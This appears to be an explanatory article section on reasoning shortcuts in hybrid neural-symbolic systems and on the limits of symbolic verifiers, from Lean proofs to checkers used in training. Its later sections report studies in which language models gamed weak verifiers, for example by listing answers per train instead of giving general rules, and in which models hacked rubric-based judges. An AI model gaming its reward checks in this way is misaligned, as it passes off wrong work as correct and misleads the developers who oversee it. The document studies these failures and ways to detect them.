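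Passing the swap test is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a system sees pictures of two hands playing rock, paper, scissors and is told only who won. If it swapped the names "rock" and "paper", it would get the winner wrong when those two met. But it could call rock "paper", paper "scissors" and scissors "rock", and still get every result right. Rotating the names the other way also works, so there are three valid groundings, including the intended one, even though no single swap works.

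In one of the paper's examples, four outputs must stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight groundings satisfy this. Labelling the second output as 1 leaves two of them, not the four given in the paper, and labelling the first or last output as well would leave only one.

Takemura and colleagues' program can check whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts before anyone trains a network. This problem is coNP-complete, so no method can solve it in polynomial time for all rule sets unless P = NP. Finding the smallest repair is also hard in general.

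Their analysis of symmetry, as Xu (2026) pointed out in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, assumes that all concepts take values from one shared set, as digits do. It therefore needs care when concepts have different sets of values. In CLE4EVR, a benchmark of simple scenes, colours and shapes have separate sets of different sizes. Padding these sets to a common size makes 90.91% of the pairs of valid groundings appear unrelated by symmetry. When Xu gave each concept its own relabelling, the figure was 0%.

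### Remedies and what they achieve

Every remedy except ensembles narrows one part of the counting formula. Ensembles leave the shortcuts in place and try to reveal them. The table gives results for DeepProbLog. The prototype result comes from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025), and the others come from Marconato and colleagues' 2023 experiments. Concept F1 measures how well the system identifies the concepts, and a perfect score is 100%.

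| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled concepts | Penalises misread concepts | Human labels, possibly for every combination | Driving scenes: concept F1 from 39.4% to 60.5% |
| Several tasks at once | One grounding must satisfy all the rules | Answers for every task | Sums and products: concept F1 from 0.0% (sums only) to 99.8% |
| Reconstruction | The symbols must contain enough information to redraw the input | A second network, and inputs simple enough to redraw | Restricted digit sums: concept F1 stayed at 0.1% |
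| Separate processing | The network reads each object by itself | Someone must separate the objects | Complete digit sums: models with shortcuts from 96.7% to 0% |
| Prototypes | Compares each input with labelled examples | A few labels, and concepts that form clusters | Restricted digit sums: concept F1 from 4% to 96% |
| Ensembles | Trains several networks and flags disagreement | Usually 5 to 10 networks | Removes no shortcuts |

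Where it applies, separate processing takes the least effort of these. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on every pair of digits until they had 30 that fitted the sums almost perfectly. When the network saw both digits at once, between 82.9% and 100% of the systems learned a shortcut, depending on the type of hybrid. A network that sees both digits can report "4 and 5" for any pair that adds up to 9. When the network had to read each digit alone, no system learned a shortcut.

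The result was the same for three-bit parity, where the shortcut rate fell from 100% to 0%. If one network reads all the bits, it can swap 0 and 1 only by flipping all three, which changes the parity. With two bits, flipping both leaves the parity unchanged, so the shortcut would still work.

Even when a system processes each input separately, a rule can still give the right answer when one input is misread. Xu trained systems on several arithmetic tasks, ten times each, and found 94 cases of a right answer based on wrong digits. All of them were multiplications by zero, where misreading the other digit doesn't change the answer. Independent misreadings would have produced about 6.2 such cases per run, and Xu observed 9.4, so roughly two thirds of the cases need no special explanation. Reasoning shortcuts are a minor problem on tasks like these when the data is complete and the network is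 suitable.

Hybrid systems can still learn the wrong concepts when the training data lacks some combinations of them. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the training set has only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. A sum of 12 could come from 4 and 8 or from 3 and 9. Three types of hybrid, all of which classified each digit separately, had F1 scores of 85% to 99% for the sums but at most 0.3% for the digits. Random guessing would get about 10%, so these systems had learned a consistent but wrong mapping from images to digits.

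DeepProbLog's digit score stayed at 0.1% with concept labels alone, and also with only a penalty that encourages the system to use all ten digits equally often. Using both raised the score to 88.0%, and adding reconstruction raised it to 96.2%. With all three, semantic loss reached only 47.2%, so a combination that works for one design may fail for another.

Reconstruction alone helps little because it excludes only groundings that merge different concepts. If a system consistently calls every 3 a "4" and every 4 a "3", it can still redraw both. In the three-bit example, perfect reconstruction reduces the 65,536 groundings to $4!\times4! = 576$. Labels for six of the eight combinations would then be enough to leave only the intended grounding, whereas without reconstruction all eight would need labels. But the number of combinations doubles with every extra yes-or-no concept, so labelling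 most of them soon becomes impractical.

Training on several tasks at once can be very effective if the tasks complement each other. Suppose the system has to give the product as well as the sum. A sum of 9 and a product of 20 can come only from 4 and 5, and a sum of 5 and a product of 6 only from 2 and 3. This leaves four of the original 60 readings, because the system could still swap the digits within either pair. The 2026 survey states that only the intended reading remains, but that requires a third pair that links the first two, such as 4 and 3 with the product 12.

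Designers can sometimes get a similar effect by adding a rule. If the driving system also has a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once, it can no longer report a pedestrian as a red light when the real light is green. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) proposes a related method that uses general facts about how concepts relate as a soft preference during training and needs no concept labels. Extra rules do not suit every task, however. For example, any further constraint on addition would change what addition means.

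BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions, is much harder. Without concept labels, DeepProbLog's F1 was 71.4% for the actions and 39.4% for the concepts. Labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%. Training the network on the concepts alone gave a concept score of at most 60.3%, so much of the remaining error probably comes from perception or poor labels. The gap of about 21 points between the concept scores with and without labels is therefore a better estimate than the full shortfall from 100% of what the system lost by learning the concepts from actions alone.

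### One labelled example per concept

Prototypes use a small number of labels more efficiently. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's network turns each picture into a point $z$, and the average position of the labelled examples of concept $c$ is its prototype $\mu_c$. The probability of a concept falls with the distance from its prototype:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'}e^{-\lVert z-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2}}.$$

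When the rules require a change, each picture's point moves most strongly in relation to the prototypes it is already near. The network therefore has to take account of visual similarity as well as satisfy the rules. In an ordinary hybrid, the labels directly affect only the labelled pictures, and the network learns to classify the rest from the rules alone.

With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd. On Kand-Logic, in which the system judges patterns of coloured shapes, it rose from 25% to 94%.

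The rules of Sudoku cannot determine which digit is which, because renaming all the digits in a valid 4 × 4 board leaves it valid. There are $4! = 24$ ways to do so. Galván-López and colleagues trained systems on boards of handwritten digits labelled only as valid or invalid. A method without prototypes identified 32% of the digits, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Their own method, given one labelled picture of each digit, identified 99%.

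These results depend on the examples of each concept forming a separate cluster. Handwritten digits cluster well, but a concept such as "the road is clear" can look different in every scene. Prototypes also can't correct a misleading similarity in the network's representations. If the network places waterbirds and lakes close together, the labelled waterbird may tie the concept to the lake instead of the bird.

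### Making a system report its doubt

If the available rules and labels cannot remove a shortcut, a system can at least show which concepts are uncertain. The method *bears* trains several networks, encouraging them to learn different mappings from inputs to concepts that all fit the answers. One network may predict a pedestrian where another predicts a red light. Averaging their predictions gives each of these concepts a probability of about 50%, while the networks still make the same predictions for green lights. A user would then know to distrust the pedestrian and red-light predictions, or to collect labels for those concepts.

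A single ordinary network often cannot represent this uncertainty. Suppose the task is to say whether two binary digits differ, the picture shows 1 and 0, and the valid readings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A network that gives each digit a separate 50% probability also puts 25% on (0, 0) and 25% on (1, 1), which lead to the wrong answer. It can give the right answer 100% probability only by putting all its probability on one reading. Averaging the pair probabilities from several networks avoids this, because each network can put all its probability on one valid pair.

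The survey reports that *bears* made hybrids better at detecting their own shortcuts, and that the uncertainty was useful for choosing which concepts to label. However, agreement among the networks does not prove that a grounding is correct, since they may all have learned the same wrong one.

### Whether wrong concepts matter if the answers are right

Defenders of hybrid systems can reply that a reasoning shortcut, by definition, leaves the answers accurate. A shortcut also doesn't stop a system from following the rules if its design enforces them when it answers. Marconato and colleagues accept in their survey that reasoning shortcuts are not an issue if the only goal is accurate answers that follow the rules. They describe a game in which an agent must fetch a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. An agent that swaps the names of the two objects does just as well, because the task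 treats them alike.

The reply is sound for a fixed task whose inputs resemble the training data. It already fails for new combinations, as the wrong answer to 2 + 4 showed, and it does not cover three of the main reasons for building a hybrid system:

- **Reuse.** The ambulance needs to tell pedestrians from red lights, and the original car did not. A later rule can also build on the confusion. If the car has to learn to stop at stop signs, it may treat them as more red lights.
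- **Explanation.** A car that stops for a pedestrian may report that it stopped for a red light. The action is right and the stated reason follows from the rules, but the reason is false, much like the written reasoning that justified an answer without mentioning the hint behind it.
- **Verification.** Engineers may prove that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is active. If the network reports people as red lights, the proof does not cover them.

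The problem is worse when a model learns the rules as well as the concepts. A concept bottleneck model can combine wrong concepts with wrong rules that compensate for them, and according to the survey, these joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Even when labels make the concepts accurate, the model may still learn the wrong rules.

### Do grounding and reasoning support each other?

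The opposite question is whether a system that has grounded its symbols correctly can combine them in new ways. Shahid and Rothe (2026) tested this in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, using picture puzzles similar to Sudoku. Their system, the iterative logic tensor network, guesses every cell, then refines the guesses step by step to fit the rules better. They compared it with a version trained only for what they call grounding, and with one that received the puzzle as symbols and learned only to reason.

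The tests required three kinds of generalisation. The first used different digits as clues in the training and test puzzles. The second added arithmetic rules to puzzles that had previously required only that all digits differ. The third needed longer chains of deduction than any training puzzle. Shahid and Rothe report that the grounding-only version failed to generalise, and that the system trained on both grounding and reasoning did much better than either alternative. They conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient, and that reasoning needs its own training objective.

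The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The grounding-only version learned to go from the picture to the finished solution in one step, while the full system worked in several steps and received a training signal at each. The two therefore differed in design as well as objective, and the grounding-only version was not trained specifically to read symbols. Surprisingly, the version given perfect symbols also did worse than the one that had to read them, which suggests that they differed in something besides grounding.

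The finding also applies mainly to systems that learn part of their reasoning. If the rules are fixed and exact, as in digit addition, a system that reads the digits correctly needs no further training to add new pairs. But exact reasoning does not produce correct grounding. On MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog applied the rules of addition without error to digits it had almost always misread.

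## Does checking outputs with a symbolic verifier remove the problem?

In the hybrid systems described so far, a network reads the input and explicit rules derive the answer. In a second kind, a learned model proposes a complete output, such as a program, a logical rule or a proof, and an ordinary program accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model can try again. A proposal found through a shortcut does no harm if the check rejects every wrong proposal, so how much protection the check gives depends on what it examines.

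### An answer, a rule or a proof

Suppose a model has to find the sum of the first $n$ odd numbers. The sums begin 1, 4, 9, and the right rule is $n^2$.

The simplest check compares the model's final answer with a known one. It accepts 25 for $n=5$ whether the model added the five numbers, remembered the total or guessed, so acceptance shows only that this answer is right.

A checker can also test a rule against examples, but a wrong rule can pass. If the examples are 1, 4 and 9 for $n=1$, 2 and 3, the rule $n^2$ passes, and so does $n^2+(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$, which gives 22 instead of 16 for $n=4$. A list of the three values passes too, although it gives no answer for $n=4$.

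The third option is to check a proof. The rule holds for $n=1$. After the first $n$ odd numbers, the next one is $2n+1$, and

$$n^2+(2n+1)=(n+1)^2,$$

so if the rule holds for one value of $n$, it also holds for the next. A checker that verifies these steps has established the rule for every $n$.

### Why a complete formal proof is a special case

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has passed a check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking, and Lean is the most popular system for this among mathematicians. Its central checking program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules.

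A proof checker tests whether a proof is valid, regardless of how it was found. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a language model's invented steps do no harm, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A model that relies on shortcuts may waste many attempts, but its failures are visible, whereas an image classifier that relies on the background gives no such warning when it is wrong.

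The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a good example. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. He had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They gave four reasons:

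1. The formal statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with the one in Mathlib.
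4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also recorded that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out declaring the desired theorem to be an axiom and "proving" it in one line.

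Only the first point required people to judge what the mathematics means, and the text they had to judge was short. In ordinary notation, the statement is

$$\zeta(s)=0 \ \text{ and }\ s\neq -2,-4,-6,\dots \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

People had to check that line and the definitions it uses, such as that of the zeta function $\zeta$. Computers could check the rest.

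### What a proof leaves unchecked

A proof checker cannot determine whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a programmer wants to verify a sorting program and specifies only that its output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof of this would be valid. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

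If a mis-stated theorem is false, people tend to notice the mistake because no valid proof exists. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n\geq 3$. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so $a=b=c=0$ is a counterexample. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is true but weaker than intended, like the sorting specification, can still be proved, so checking the proof doesn't reveal the mistake.

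The statement can also be correct but cover less than readers assume. Of the 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results. Xena adds that stating some theorems can take thousands of lines of definitions, which makes such gaps harder to spot.

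Software proofs have similar limits. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work, done with Theorem, started from existing *fuzz tests*, which look for failures by running a library on many generated inputs. A proof can instead cover every possible input up to a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the programs cannot crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion (a check written into the code), but the guarantee applies only to 239 test entry points and to inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux.

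A library that decoded every photograph with red and blue swapped could still satisfy that guarantee. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes *logic bugs*, which break the implicit rules for how software should work but rarely in a way that automated tools detect. Bugs can also be in code that the proofs don't cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of a test of a program with proofs in Lean. In 105 million runs, the test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered.

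A valid formal proof also does not show that the written argument that comes with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\geq-1$. The proof factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x=0$, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid proof. The original argument was still wrong, much as a model's written reasoning can be wrong when its answer is right.

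Bastounis and colleagues also found less obvious mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. In one estimate, the written paper uses four extra derivatives and the closest Lean version uses five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not say that the written proof is wrong. They also show that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Experts can still check a single short statement, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

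### When a list passes for a rule

Developers also use checkers to train models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks each answer, and training makes accepted answers more likely. If the program accepts some kind of wrong answer, training can reinforce that kind too.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a logic puzzle. A model receives descriptions of several trains and their cars, and the direction each train travels. It has to write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the answer for each train, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east". GPT-5 wrote one such list in the form of a rule, in which a train goes east if it has one of several individually named cars.

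A checker that only compares a rule's predictions with the given examples accepts the lists as well. If $h$ is the model's answer, $x_i$ a train and $y_i$ its direction, the reward is

$$R(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h(x_i)=y_i \text{ for every given train } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward does not depend on what $h$ would predict for any other train. In the examples, a train's name predicts its direction perfectly, just as location predicted shape in the pictures of stars and moons.

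To detect the lists, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars but kept their colours and other properties. They then applied the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works, but a statement about "train 0" no longer refers to anything. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed with the original names and failed with the new ones.

As far as the researchers could tell, eight of the models had no RLVR training, and none took a shortcut. Of the six models trained with RLVR, four did. The table shows results for some of the models on the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is the sum of the two before it, because a rule that passes after renaming also passes the original check.

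| Model | General rule | Shortcut | Accepted by a check on the given examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The check on the given examples would have ranked GPT-5 nano first, well ahead of GPT-5, although nano almost never found a general rule.

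Shortcuts became more common as the puzzles got harder. Across all models, 40 occurred in the easier ten levels and 458 in the harder ten, though nano alone produced about three quarters of the total. This is probably because a model can make a list from the puzzle alone, however complex the rule is. As rules become harder to find, listing becomes the easiest way to earn the reward.

More computation also led to more shortcuts. In 1,000 puzzles at each effort level, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. But it also found general rules much more often, so the extra computation seems to have helped it find both kinds of acceptable answer.

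The comparison between models cannot show that RLVR caused the shortcuts, because the models differ in many other ways. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding one based on the ordinary check and the other based on the check with new names. About halfway through 500 training steps, the first copy began scoring better with the original names than with the new ones, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy's gap stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that a weak check can cause shortcuts, although it comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

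### Why acceptance records do not reveal the errors

A rising reward can hide a fall in correct answers. In Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, $p$ is the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, then

$$\text{share of correct answers}=p(1-q).$$

Suppose $p$ rises from 50% to 80% during training while $q$ rises from 10% to 50%. The average reward goes up by 30 points, but the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 40%.

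Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably detect, from the training record alone, whether the checker has accepted wrong answers. The checker would accept and reject the same answers either way, so the record would be identical, and more data from the same checker would not help. A person can see that "train 0 goes east" is not a general rule, but only by using knowledge that the checker does not contain.

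Their remedy is to check by other means whether some of the accepted answers are correct, and to use the results to adjust the training. In an experiment with a language model, this reversed the fall in correct answers.

### How to strengthen a check

Developers can also improve the checker itself. The main options need different things and miss different errors.

| Remedy | What it needs | What can still get through |
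|---|---|---|
| Hidden variants of the problem | A way to generate variants with known answers | Shortcuts that work on the variants too |
| Checks on every step | Exact rules for what counts as a valid step | A valid solution to a mis-stated problem |
| A stricter verifier | A more accurate judge, often at greater cost | Whatever errors the judge still accepts |

Renaming is an easy way to make variants, but it catches only answers that depend on names. A model could list the full set of colours and lengths for each eastbound train, and that answer would still pass after renaming. Testing the answer on new trains would be more likely to reveal the problem.

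Step-level checks need the most preparation. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales. AI has greatly reduced that work, and in 2026 Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Outside mathematics, someone still has to define a valid step. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) did this for decisions governed by explicit policies by turning the policies into programs that score both the decision and the reasons for it. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on deliberately flawed versions of these checks. In every repeat of the experiment, one check that was too lenient led to a lower true reward than exact checking. Rewarding only the final decision also worked poorly, because the rewards levelled off within a few training steps and left the model little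 to learn from.

### Pictures and everyday language

Nobody can write the exact rules that a complete checker for photographs would need. To check the answer "waterbird", a program would have to recognise waterbirds in pixels, which is the task the model was meant to learn. A checker can confirm that "stop" follows from "there is a pedestrian", but it cannot rule out that the model connects the word "pedestrian" to the wrong things in the image. Computer-generated scenes are an exception, because the program that drew the picture has a list of what is in it.

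Everyday language has a similar problem, since correct medical advice can be worded in many ways and a small change of wording can make it wrong. Developers therefore often use another language model as the judge, with a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two such judges on medical and scientific answers. The weaker one agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements and the stronger one on 92%. When the weaker judge supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. The stronger judge reduced this problem, but throughout training it gave credit for some criteria that the panel said the answers had not met.
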